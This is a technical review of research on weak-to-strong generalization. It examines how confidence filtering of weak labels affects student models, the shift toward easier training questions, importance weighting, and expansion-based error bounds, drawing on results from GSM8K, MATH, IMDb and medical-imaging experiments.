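Guo and Yang's experiment also doesn't test the effect of a smaller training set. They keep the answers to every version of a question, so if each question had five versions, keeping half the questions would yield 2.5 times as many training examples as the original set. For the same-size comparison, they sampled from these to match the number of examples used for the unfiltered student. The filtered students therefore trained on fewer distinct questions but at least as many examples. Some of the improvement may also come from the variations, since re-weighting the answers without dropping any raised scores on ETHICS too.

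Shi and colleagues did reduce the number of examples, and filtering helped in all four of their combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, the Llama student rose from 75.2% to 80.3% and the DeepSeek student from 62.4% to 71.1%. On MATH, PGR rose from 36% to 113% for Llama and from 66% to 120% for DeepSeek. These results are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best thresholds. As the threshold rose, label accuracy kept rising, but the students improved only up to a point and then got worse.

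The best threshold also varied in an experiment with preference labels, which record which of two answers a person prefers. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a confidence filter on the examples that determine how much each training pair counts. On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, with 40% of the labels wrong, the trained model won 60.3% of comparisons at a threshold of 0.55, 61.1% at 0.60 and 52.6% at 0.70. On HH, a dataset of chatbot conversations, with 20% of the labels wrong, it won 60.0%, 65.1% and 68.0% at the same thresholds. At higher noise on HH, a threshold of 0.60 was best.

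That is the opposite of what the break-even rule suggests, since noisier labels should justify a stricter filter. But the measurements are erratic. At the loosest threshold on TL;DR, the win rate was 6 points lower with 20% noise than with 30%, so small differences between thresholds probably don't mean much.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

In a related experiment, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) replaces the filter with a budget, where a correct label costs $1 and a weak label costs 10 cents in an invented currency. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the weak labels, and the student, Llama 3 8B, trained on them before training on the correct ones. In the basic version, correct labels weren't assigned specifically to questions that were easy for the supervisor, so the comparison comes closer than a filter does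 to separating the effect of label accuracy from that of quantity.

The best way to divide the money changed with the budget. These are averages over three yes-or-no tasks:

| Budget | Best student accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At $257, a 90% share means roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money going to each. Mallen and Belrose explain the pattern by how quickly the student stops improving. Weak labels are a cheap way to improve an untrained student, but once the student has learned most of what it can from them, spending another dollar on correct labels helps more.

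Under the bound from the previous theorem, ten weak labels are worth more than one correct label whenever the noise is below about 34%, whatever the budget. The bound therefore can't explain the experiment, in which weak labels lost their value as the budget grew. This loss suggests that their errors did not average out.

Xu and colleagues found a more extreme version of this on the tissue images, where adding weak labels hurt the student when it already had many expert labels. They mixed BiomedCLIP's labels with expert labels and measured by AUC how well the student separated cancerous images from healthy ones. With only 10 expert labels, adding 50,000 weak ones raised the AUC from 0.579 to 0.846. With 5,000 expert labels, the AUC fell from 0.970 without weak labels to 0.954 with 1,000 of them and 0.874 with 50,000.

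Weak labels went from helping to hurting at about 100 expert labels, when a student trained on the expert labels alone overtook BiomedCLIP. Unlike Mallen and Belrose, Xu and colleagues trained on both kinds of label at once, so a large number of weak labels could outweigh the expert ones. They advise adding weak labels only while the student trained on expert labels does worse than the weak labeller on validation data. This rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 settings.

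### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the filters. Burns et al. kept at most a fifth of the examples, Guo and Yang kept half the questions and enlarged the data, and Lang et al. and Shi et al. picked the setting that scored best. A filter with a well-chosen threshold should rarely do much worse than no filter, because the threshold can always be set to keep every example.

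A larger difference is that the student may be able to learn the supervisor's errors. The theorem assumes these errors are random, and random errors tend to cancel out as examples accumulate. Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of science questions, using simple classifiers trained on the internal representations of a larger model. When they built the supervisor so that the student could imitate it perfectly, the student barely improved on it. But when they instead flipped correct answers at random to give the same label accuracy, the student did substantially better than its labels.

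Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on medical images. With 27.2% of the tissue labels wrong and 10 expert labels added, the student's AUC was 0.844 with BiomedCLIP's real mistakes and 0.946 with random ones. The order reversed on chest X-rays, where BiomedCLIP labeled each image only as normal or abnormal and the student had to predict 15 separate labels. With 100 expert labels, the student's AUC was 0.619 with the real mistakes and 0.575 with random ones. Most of the conditions are rare, so random flips create far more false positives than there are true cases, while a general "abnormal" label still provides some information about each condition.

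If errors are systematic, the break-even rule overvalues keeping every example, because more examples also teach the mistakes more thoroughly. This may explain why filtering helped Shi and colleagues' Llama student on GSM8K even though the supervisor was already 74.8% accurate, about the level at which filtering had stopped helping in Burns and colleagues' tests. Without filtering, the Llama student had recovered only 7% of the performance gap, so it was scarcely better than its supervisor and had a lot to gain from the removal of errors that the filter could detect.

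The form of the labels may also matter. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues' students trained on probabilities, so an uncertain label such as 0.55 already had less influence than a confident one, and dropping it would change little. Shi and colleagues' students trained on complete written solutions, and a wrong solution counted as much as a right one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in chess, where each label was a single move.

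Students also differ in how many examples they need. The theorem assumes that excess error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so keeping a tenth of them multiplies the size term by 3.2. If error shrank with the fourth root instead, the factor would be 1.8, and keeping a tenth at 2% noise would reduce the excess error by 26% rather than raise the bound by 32%. A student that learned the task in its original training may be closer to the fourth-root case. In Mallen and Belrose's tests on MMLU, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's existing knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels.

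Stronger students should therefore tolerate stricter filters, but they may also need them less, since Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. The training set can also be too small. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports a simulation with an 85.1%-accurate supervisor. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted its training set perfectly but only roughly matched its supervisor on the test. With 2,000, it did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved at first and then got worse as training continued.

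Shi and colleagues attribute the fall that followed the initial rise to the loss of hard questions and less common topics. But the break-even rule predicts a similar curve even when the mix of questions stays the same, as the values 0.160, 0.245, 0.162 and 0.092 show. Raising the threshold in their experiment both shrank the training set and changed its mix of questions, so the fall alone doesn't show that the change in mix caused it.

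## How filtering changes the mix of training questions

Filtering weak labels by confidence changes the difficulty and topics of the training questions. Researchers have measured this shift on mathematics problems, but its effect on the student is harder to measure.

### The retained distribution

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing question x from the original pool, c(x) its confidence score and θ the threshold. The retained questions then have the distribution

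p_retained(x) = p(x) / coverage if c(x) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

The filtered distribution is the original one restricted to questions whose weak labels meet the confidence threshold, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. If one retained question was twice as common as another before filtering, it still is afterwards. The correct answer to each question also stays the same, so filtering changes only which questions the student sees.

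With self-consistency, chance also affects whether a question passes. If s(x) is the probability that question x passes, the formula becomes

p_retained(x) = p(x) × s(x) / coverage

Modest differences in how consistently the supervisor answers a question lead to large differences in how often the question passes the filter. Suppose the threshold is 70%. If the supervisor gives its most common answer with probability 90%, the question passes 99% of the time. At 70% it passes 65% of the time, and at 30% only about 1% of the time.

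An invented pool of 3,000 questions shows what this does to the mix:

| Difficulty | Questions | Correct weak labels | Retained | Correct among retained | Share of retained set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 | 760 (95%) | 70% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 300 | 240 (80%) | 26% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 50 | 25 (50%) | 4% |
| All | 3,000 | 1,700 (57%) | 1,150 | 1,025 (89%) | 100% |

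Filtering raises purity from 57% to 89% but cuts the share of hard questions in the training set from 33% to 4%. If the test has equal numbers of each kind of question, hard questions still count for a third of the student's score.

Much of the gain in purity comes from the change in mix. Picking 800 easy, 300 medium and 50 hard questions at random within each difficulty group would already give 910 correct labels out of 1,150, or 79%. Only the last 10 points come from telling right labels from wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty. High purity can therefore make a filter look better at spotting errors than it is.

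Even a perfect confidence score would not remove the shift. A filter that kept all 1,700 correct labels and no wrong ones would still produce a training set with only 12% hard questions, because the supervisor labeled so few hard questions correctly.

### Difficulty and topic in mathematics datasets

*DART-Math* (2024) found this pattern in data filtered with the correct answers. In rejection sampling, a model writes solutions to problems with known answers, and the experimenter keeps only the solutions that reach the right answer. One dataset built this way, part of the MetaMathQA collection, starts from the MATH training problems, which people have sorted into five levels of difficulty. Level 5, the hardest, has the most problems in the original set. But over half of them were missing from the filtered dataset, and Level 5 supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, the smallest share of any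 level.

When the answers are known, sampling more attempts can bring hard problems back into the training set. *DART-Math* reports that, given enough tries, models could find a correct answer to more than 99% of 500 MATH problems. A confidence filter can't use this approach, because a correct answer that appears once in a hundred samples has a self-consistency of only 1%.

Shi and colleagues measured the shift in weak-to-strong training itself. In their experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised the 70B model, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B Base. The training questions were 7,000 problems from GSM8K and 6,000 from MATH. The supervisors were ready-made chat models, so the researchers didn't fine-tune them first. For each self-consistency threshold, they trained a fresh copy of the student on the retained solutions for two epochs.

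On MATH, the average difficulty of the training questions fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 at the 100% threshold, which required all ten samples to agree. The share of questions at Levels 1 and 2 rose, while the share at Levels 4 and 5 fell. The mix of topics also changed, and several of the smaller topics shrank the most. Counting and probability fell from 10.79% of the questions to 4.31%, so a question on this topic was 40% as likely to pass the filter as the average question.

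The shift also occurs with filters other than self-consistency. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their trained trust function favoured easier chess puzzles, as measured by difficulty ratings.

### Student accuracy at each threshold

Shi and colleagues' students scored as follows:

| Self-consistency threshold | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
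| No filter | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 27.2% | 68.7% | **21.2%** |
| 40% | 79.5% | 29.8% | 71.0% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 31.4% | 70.4% | 15.8% |
| 70% | **80.3%** | **34.4%** | **71.1%** | 16.4% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 33.2% | 69.1% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 80.1% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 78.2% | 22.6% | 67.6% | not reported |
| *Weak supervisor* | 74.8% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 11.4% |
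| *Strong ceiling* | 80.4% | 33.2% | 75.7% | 19.6% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 18.2% for the unfiltered Llama student on MATH and, in one place, 34.0% for the best filtered student. Only the appendix figures match the paper's PGR values.

The Llama results on MATH show the clearest rise and fall. Accuracy climbed from 27.2% at the 30% threshold to 34.4% at 70%, then dropped to 22.6% at 100%. The student trained at the 100% threshold did worse than its own supervisor, even though its labels were the most accurate of the series. The drop from the peak is 59 of the 500 test questions, or about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were tested. The differences between the 70%, 80% and 90% thresholds are nine questions at most and may be due to chance.

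The DeepSeek student did best on MATH at the 30% threshold, and its accuracy mostly declined at higher thresholds. At 90%, it was barely better than its supervisor. A test on 5,000 questions confirmed the first part of the decline: the student scored 20.0%, 17.6% and 16.8% at thresholds of 30%, 40% and 50%. The DeepSeek supervisor answered only 11.4% of the MATH test correctly, about half as many as the Llama supervisor. Its samples probably also agreed less often, in which case the same threshold would have removed many more questions.

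On GSM8K, strict filtering did little harm. Raising the threshold from 70% to 100% lowered the Llama student's score by 2.1 points, which is within the range of chance, and the DeepSeek student's by 3.6 points, about two standard errors. Both still scored well above the students trained without a filter.

Shi and colleagues also tried three classification tasks, with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Here they computed the confidence score from the supervisor's outputs for each class. On SciQ, they tried only a 60% threshold, which raised accuracy by less than a point. On the other two tasks, they report results at four thresholds from 60% to 90%. On PAWS, where the task is to say whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, accuracy stayed within half a point of the unfiltered result at every threshold. On questions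 about justice from the ETHICS dataset, the largest change was a gain of one point.

There was no clear rise and fall on these tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that the different confidence score made the gains smaller. On PAWS, the gains may also have been smaller because the supervisor was already right 90% of the time. If it was also confident about most sentence pairs, even the strictest threshold would have removed few of them. The evidence that strict filtering does serious harm therefore comes mainly from MATH.

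### Whether the shift caused the fall

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the change in mix. They argue that a student can generalize from the retained questions to the discarded ones only if the two sets are similar, and that a stricter threshold makes them less similar.

This is plausible, but a stricter threshold also shortened the training by leaving fewer examples. The researchers updated the student once for every 128 examples and went through the data twice. With one solution per question, all 6,000 MATH questions would give about 94 updates. If only 1,000 questions passed the filter, there would be about 16. A student trained so briefly might do badly on any mix of questions. The paper doesn't say how many questions passed at each threshold, so readers can't estimate how much of the fall to expect from the smaller training set alone.

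Students lost more from strict filtering on MATH than on GSM8K. The distribution shift could explain this difference, since MATH covers a wider range of difficulty and topics. But the supervisors were also much weaker on MATH, so a strict threshold probably left fewer examples there, which could also explain the larger loss.

A direct test would compare the filtered set with a random set of the same size and purity that kept the original mix of questions. Shi and colleagues did not run this comparison, and it may not be possible with the weak labels alone. In the invented pool above, a set of 1,150 questions with the original mix would need about 383 hard ones. The supervisor labeled only 200 hard questions correctly, so the set's purity could not exceed 84%, compared with 89% in the filtered set. An experimenter who had the correct answers could raise it to 89% by correcting some of the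 wrong labels.

Another test of the effect of training set size would take less work. The experimenter could randomly remove questions from the set that passes at the 70% threshold until it is the same size as the set that passes at 100%. If a Llama student trained on this smaller set also scored about 23% on MATH, the loss of examples and training steps would be enough to explain the fall from about 34%. If it still scored about 34%, the easier mix of questions would become the most likely cause.

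Breaking down the existing scores by difficulty and topic would also be a useful check. A shift in the mix should lower scores mainly on hard questions and on topics that became rare, while a general shortage of training would probably lower scores on easy questions too. MATH gives a difficulty level and a topic for every problem, but Shi and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

In a test with matched difficulty on chess puzzles, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that an easier mix helped smaller students but not larger ones. Shi and colleagues' second stage gives discarded questions new labels. It can't separate the two effects because it adds examples as well as restoring the mix.

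### Why importance weighting can't replace missing questions

The standard correction for a skewed sample is importance weighting, which makes underrepresented examples count for more in training:

weight = share of the test / share of the training set

If the test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, each retained question in the invented pool gets a weight of 0.48 if it is easy, 1.28 if medium and 7.67 if hard. The 50 retained hard questions then count as much as 383 unweighted questions.

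This has a cost even though some hard questions remain. Half of the retained hard labels are wrong, and weighting multiplies those errors too. The weighted share of correct labels is 75%, so weighting gives up 14 of the 32 points of purity that the filter gained. The student also depends heavily on a few examples. A common measure of how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is worth is

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

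For the 1,150 retained questions, this gives about 366. The 50 hard questions may not represent the other 950, since they are the ones the supervisor was most confident about. The experimenter also has to know how hard each question is, which is rare outside a benchmark.

If the filter removes every hard question, there is nothing left to weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted training loss is then always lower than the true loss (the average penalty for errors on the test distribution). The difference is the part of the loss that comes from the missing region:

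true loss = weighted training loss + loss from the missing region

Suppose the test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and no hard questions remain in training. One student has an average loss of 0.1 on easy questions, 0.4 on medium ones and 2.0 on hard ones. Its true loss is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, but its weighted training loss is only 0.5 / 3, or 0.17. A second student differs only in its loss on hard questions, which is 0.5. Its true loss is 0.33, but its weighted training loss is also 0.17, so training does not favor it over the first student.

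Fang and colleagues use an example to show that the student may still do well by luck. Points lie in a two-by-two grid of squares, and the task is to predict whether a point is red or blue. The training set has 200 points, all from the two squares on the left, where points in the upper square are red and points in the lower one are blue. The test uses all four squares.

In one version, the squares on the right have the same colours as their neighbours on the left, so a student that extends the horizontal boundary across the grid gets everything right. In the other, the colours on the right are swapped, so the same student is wrong about every point on the right and its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The training points look the same in both versions, so no way of weighting them could show which boundary is correct.

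*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) rules out importance weighting because the paper treats the decision to label a question or leave it out as a fixed function of the question, so the training set and the omitted set never overlap. Self-consistency is slightly different because it involves chance. A question with a 1% chance of passing will occasionally get through, but each one that does would have to represent nearly a hundred similar questions that didn't.

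Fang and colleagues fix this by adding data from the missing region. They start with a small, correctly labelled validation set that has the same mix as the test. A classifier trained on the training inputs picks out the validation examples that look unlike anything in training. Those examples are used directly in training, while the rest help set the importance weights. The four-squares experiment used one validation point per square, and two extra points on the right were enough for the method to do well even with the swapped colours. In weak-to-strong training, this method would require correct answers to some of the questions that the supervisor can't answer reliably.

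### Pools that were skewed before filtering

Whether a shift in the mix is harmful depends on the questions the student will later be asked. If users ask mostly easy questions, the filtered set in the invented example, which is 70% easy, may match those questions better than the original pool.

In their 2022 paper on labels from simple rules, Lang and colleagues accept that a filter may select only easy examples, but argue that the unfiltered training set is already a biased sample. For example, a rule that looks for the words "good" and "bad" labels only the reviews that contain one of them, so training on every available label still leaves out the rest. A filter adds to this bias, but filtering raised accuracy in most of their experiments, so the extra bias was evidently worth accepting in those cases.

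This reply is weaker for language models, which can attempt every question in the pool. Shi and colleagues' unfiltered training questions came from the same two benchmarks as their tests, so the filter introduced most of the mismatch. The reply is stronger outside benchmarks, where developers may have collected questions that differ from what users will ask. Keeping the original mix would then preserve that mismatch.

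Lang and colleagues recommend checking the trained model on correctly labelled examples from the full distribution, including those the rules didn't cover. In high-stakes uses, they also recommend separate checks for protected groups, since an average can hide poor results for a small group. The same kind of check would show whether a student trained on filtered labels had become worse at hard questions or rare topics, but someone would have to supply the correct answers.

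## When a student can learn what the filter removed

Importance weighting can't make up for questions that a filter has removed entirely, but a student may still answer them correctly if they resemble questions that remain. In their 2024 paper on weak-to-strong generalization, Lang and colleagues prove a theorem about when this coverage expansion occurs, meaning that the student is right on kinds of questions that had no label in training. They also prove one about pseudolabel correction, in which the student is right on a retained question whose weak label is wrong.

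### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The theory divides all possible questions into a covered set S, which have weak labels, and an uncovered set T, which have none. After filtering, S is the retained set and T is the discarded set. The theory then looks at the questions with each true answer separately. Among negative film reviews, for example, the supervisor may have labelled some of those in S correctly and called the rest positive. The label error α is the share of wrong labels in such a group, and the theory assumes that it is below one half. (The theorem from Lang and colleagues' 2022 paper grouped examples by weak label instead, so its α was a slightly different quantity.)

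The neighbourhood of a question is a set of similar questions, and the analyst chooses what counts as similar. The neighbourhood could be all fluent paraphrases of the question, or all inputs whose internal representations lie within a certain distance of the question's own. The only requirement is that if one question is a neighbour of another, the reverse also holds.

A student is robust at a question if it gives the same answer to that question and all its neighbours. Real models rarely do this for every question, so Lang and colleagues also prove versions of their results for students that usually give the same answer to a question and its neighbours. If a student's answers to a question and a random neighbour differ 1% of the time on average, then at most 10% of questions can have answers that differ from those of more than a tenth of their neighbours. These versions need a stronger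 form of expansion, which must still hold when a small share of the links between neighbours is ignored.

Expansion measures how well neighbours connect two sets of questions, A and B. It has two parameters, c and q. For every group of questions U that makes up more than a share q of B:

share of A that neighbours U > c × share of B that belongs to U

Suppose B is the discarded set, A is the correctly labelled part of the retained set, c is 0.6 and q is 0.05. For any group that makes up 10% of the discarded questions, its neighbours must make up more than 6% of the correctly labelled retained questions. Groups of 5% or less are exempt. The condition applies only to groups that could be the robust mistakes, or the robust correct answers, of the type of student being trained. A more flexible type of student can make more patterns of mistakes, so more groups have to meet the condition.

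Under these definitions, a student's mistakes on unlabelled questions can affect how well it fits its training labels. Suppose a student wrongly calls an unlabelled negative review positive. If it is robust, it also calls the paraphrases of that review positive. Some of those paraphrases may be in the training set with the correct label, "negative", and the student's answers there disagree with its training labels. A robust student that fits its labels well can therefore make only a few mistakes on unlabelled reviews, as long as the reviews it gets wrong have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

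### The bound for retained questions

Theorem 4.1 limits the student's error on the retained questions with a given true answer:

error on S ≤ 2α / (1 − 2α) × r + d + α × (1 − 1.5c)

- r is the share of these questions at which the student is not robust. At a label error of 20%, each percentage point of r adds 0.67 points to the bound.
- d is the share on which the student disagrees with the weak label.
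- The last term is the label error, reduced by expansion. Here c measures how well the correctly labelled questions connect to the wrongly labelled ones.

Without expansion, the bound would be no better than the sum of the two kinds of error. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 15% of them, it could be wrong on as many as 35% of the questions. With an expansion of 0.6 and r at 2%, the bound is 0.013 + 0.15 + 0.02, or about 18%. That is below the 20% label error, so the student must have corrected some of its supervisor's mistakes. The theorem applies only if the share of questions on which the student disagrees with the label or is not robust is at most (1 − α + 3cα) / 4, which is 29% in this example, and q is below 0.75 × (1 − 2α), or 45%.

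A student that copies its supervisor exactly never disagrees with the labels, so d is 0, but its error is still 20%. This is consistent with the theorem because such a student can't be robust. It gets the mislabelled questions wrong and their correctly labelled neighbours right, so its answers change between neighbours. With these numbers, the theorem implies that it is not robust on at least 27% of the retained questions. The theorem expresses the idea that a student improves on its supervisor when it can't copy the mistakes without answering similar questions inconsistently.

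### The bound for discarded questions

Theorem 4.2 limits the error on questions that had no label at all:

error on T ≤ (1 + α / (1 − 2α)) × r + max( q, (d − cα) / (c × (1 − 2α)) )

Here r is the share of discarded questions at which the student is not robust, while α and d still refer to the retained ones. The first term counts every non-robust question as a possible mistake and is slightly larger when the labels are noisy. The second term is the larger of two numbers. One is q, because the expansion condition doesn't apply to sets of mistakes smaller than q and so can't rule them out. The other is a limit on the student's mistakes on the discarded questions, based on how often it disagrees with its training labels. Dividing by c makes this limit weaker when the retained and discarded questions are poorly connected.

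The term cα is subtracted because some disagreement with the weak labels is a good sign. A student that answers discarded questions correctly should also be right on their mislabelled neighbours in the training set, which means disagreeing with the weak labels there. The theorem therefore requires two kinds of expansion. Mistakes on discarded questions must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and correct answers must have enough wrongly labelled ones. It also requires that d + r be less than c × (1 − q − α).

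When c is 1 and both q and r are 0, the bound becomes (d − α) / (1 − 2α), the relation in Lang and colleagues' 2022 theorem for equal noise rates. That theorem assumed that the supervisor's mistakes were unrelated to the student's input. Expansion is a weaker assumption, so the theory can cover cases in which both models receive the same question. The theory also requires no minimum coverage, whereas Lang and colleagues show that an earlier expansion theorem, adapted to partly labelled data, applies only if at least two thirds of the examples have labels.

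### Cleaner labels with a weaker guarantee

In a hypothetical comparison of two filters, the stricter one leaves fewer wrong labels, but the questions it keeps are less closely connected to the ones it discards.

| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Label error, α | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Expansion, c | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Disagreement with the weak labels, d | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Non-robust share, r | 0.02 | 0.02 |
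| Exempt group size, q | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Precondition, d + r < c(1 − q − α) | 0.17 < 0.45 | 0.07 < 0.18 |
| First term | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Second term | 0.083 | 0.222 |
| **Bound on error for discarded questions** | **0.11** | **0.24** |

For the loose filter, the second term is (0.15 − 0.12) / (0.6 × 0.6). For the strict one, it is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.9). The strict filter's labels have a quarter of the errors, yet its guarantee for discarded questions is more than twice as bad because expansion drops from 0.6 to 0.2. If expansion had stayed at 0.6, the strict filter's bound would have been about 0.07, and the strict filter would have been better at any expansion above roughly 0.38. A strict filter also discards more questions, so this bound applies to a larger part of the test.

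The comparison depends on Theorem 4.2's assumption that discarded questions connect to both correctly and wrongly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues prove a looser bound that needs only the connection to correctly labelled questions:

error on T ≤ r + max( q, d / (c × (1 − α)) )

With the same numbers, this gives 0.33 for the loose filter and 0.28 for the strict one, so the order reverses. Cleaner labels can come with a worse guarantee, depending on how the two sets connect, but a student with a worse guarantee doesn't always perform worse.

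### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, half for training and half for testing. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. The rule labelled only 6% of the reviews. Both students were simple linear classifiers. One received the words in each review, and the other a representation from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings close together.

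| Test reviews | Share of test | Rule | Word-based student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, negative | 4% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Labelled, positive | 2% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Unlabelled, negative | 46% | none | 100% | 85.8% |
| Unlabelled, positive | 48% | none | 0% | 74.9% |
| All | 100% | none | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The word-based student copied the rule exactly and called all other reviews negative. The same kind of classifier scored 84.9% when trained on correct labels, but two words were enough to fit the weak labels perfectly, so training did not require the student to learn any others. The SentenceBERT student had no such shortcut and came within 8 points of the 89.4% it reached with correct labels, although 94% of the reviews had no weak label.

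To measure expansion, the researchers needed neighbours that the rule labels differently or not at all. In one example, the rule gives a positive label to a negative review that calls watching a film "an incredible burden". It gives no label to a paraphrase without "incredible", and the correct label to one that uses "horrible" instead. The researchers generated such paraphrases with language models, trained the SentenceBERT student five times on different subsets of the data, and used the lowest expansion they found.

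On labelled reviews, the theory correctly predicted that the student would improve on its labels for negative reviews and might not for positive ones. For negative reviews, expansion was 0.85 and the bound was 5%, below the label error of 11%. The student's worst run had an error of 4%. For positive reviews, expansion was 0.50 and the bound was 37%, above the label error of 33%. The worst run had an error of 35%. On unlabelled reviews, the bounds were 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones, and the worst-run errors were 16% and 29%.

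These bounds are somewhat optimistic because Lang and colleagues left out the term for non-robust questions. The omission matters most for unlabelled negative reviews, where expansion to correctly labelled reviews was only 0.16. At that value, the theorem applies only if the student is robust on all but about 2% of those reviews. Five training runs may also miss the group of mistakes with the lowest expansion. The researchers prove that a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate of expansion, but finding the worst group exactly would take too much computation.

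The test is also easier than confidence filtering in one respect. Whether a review had a label depended on two words, which a paraphrase could add or remove without making the review harder to judge. A confidence filter tends to discard hard questions, and a paraphrase of a hard question is usually still hard. The filter would probably discard most of these paraphrases too, leaving few links between the discarded and retained questions. For the theory to predict coverage expansion after such a filter, neighbours would have to be related by more than rewording.

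### Does the theory explain the fall on MATH?

Shi and colleagues use these theorems to support their explanation of why accuracy falls at strict thresholds. In an appendix, they restate both bounds and argue that filtering helps by lowering the label error α, but only while the distributions of S and T stay similar.

However, the theorems require expansion, not similar distributions. In the film-review test, the student did well on T even though S and T had no reviews in common and negative reviews outnumbered positive ones by two to one in S but not in T. Similar distributions don't guarantee expansion, since two sets of mathematics problems could have the same mix of topics and difficulty levels without any problem in one being a neighbour of a problem in the other. Shi and colleagues don't measure expansion, so the shifts they report in difficulty and topic are indirect evidence at most.

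Their argument is easier to defend if "similar" refers to the mistakes that students make. Lang and colleagues compare expansion to a distance measure used in research on domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another. The distance is small if any set of mistakes a student could make is about equally common in both sets of questions. They suggest informally, without a theorem, that good expansion and a robust student make the distance small. It would be large if strict filtering left a training set on which failures at hard problems rarely showed up.

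The theorems are also hard to apply to mathematics because they group questions by true answer and compare neighbours within a group. This works when the only answers are "positive" and "negative", but two algebra problems solved by the same method usually have different numerical answers. A student that learns the method from one problem and applies it to the other shows the kind of generalization Shi and colleagues have in mind, but the theorems would not count the two problems as useful neighbours. An extension might group problems by method instead of answer. As it stands, the appendix offers a plausible explanation of the fall but does not prove it.

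Estimating expansion at each threshold could test the explanation. If expansion fell sharply between the 70% and 100% thresholds, as the Llama student's score on MATH did, the explanation would be much stronger. If expansion barely changed, the smaller number of examples would be the more likely cause of the lower score.

### Overlap density

Expansion is a property of whole sets, so it doesn't directly identify which examples help a student learn the discarded material. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that the useful examples are those with both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. They call the share of such examples the overlap density.

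In a film review, the word "horrible" could be an easy pattern and sarcasm a hard one. A supervisor that recognizes only the word labels a sarcastic review correctly if it contains "horrible". From enough of these reviews, a stronger student can learn that this kind of sarcasm signals a negative opinion, and can then recognize sarcastic negative reviews that contain no obvious negative words.

Their model sorts examples into three main groups. Easy-only examples have reliable labels but lack the hard pattern. Hard-only examples contain the hard pattern, but their labels are too unreliable to teach it. Overlap examples have reliable labels and contain the hard pattern. Only the overlap examples are therefore useful for learning the hard pattern, and they may be a small part of the training set.

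Shin and colleagues connect this idea to expansion with a bound for hard-only questions that had no weak label:

error ≤ r + max( q, d / (c × (1 − ε)) )

This has the same form as Lang and colleagues' looser bound, but d is now the student's disagreement with the weak labels on overlap examples, and ε is the label error on those examples. If d is 5%, ε is 10%, c is 0.5 and r is 2%, the error is at most about 13%, as long as q is no more than 11%. The number of overlap examples doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters indirectly because a student needs enough of them to learn the hard pattern.

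### Finding the overlap examples

Real data doesn't come with its patterns marked, so Shin and colleagues detect overlap examples in two steps.

1. They sort the weakly labelled examples by the supervisor's confidence. An algorithm that looks for an abrupt change in a series of numbers picks a threshold, and examples below it count as hard-only.
2. For each remaining example, they calculate its similarity to every hard-only example, using a neural network's last-layer activations, and keep the highest value. The same algorithm picks a second threshold. Examples above it count as overlap, and the rest count as easy-only.

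The second step works because overlap examples share the hard pattern with hard-only examples, while easy-only examples don't. In a simplified model with normally distributed features, overlap examples are provably more similar to hard-only examples, on average, than easy-only examples are. Sorting errors become more likely as the features become noisier or more numerous. The first step can also go wrong on real data, since a supervisor may be unsure about a question that is badly worded or has no clear answer. An example that resembles such a question would then count as overlap without teaching the student anything useful.

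Shin and colleagues tested the idea with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising Llama 3 8B on 19 datasets. They trained only a linear classifier on Llama's internal representations and varied the share of detected overlap examples from 0% to 100%. In general, the student improved as this share rose. It approached the strong ceiling on some datasets but did about as well as its supervisor, or worse, on others. The researchers attribute these weaker results to too few overlap examples or poor detection of them.

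In this experiment, the effect of overlap is hard to separate from the effect of label accuracy. Raising the share of overlap examples also removes hard-only examples, which have the least reliable labels, so an ordinary confidence filter might produce part of the gain.

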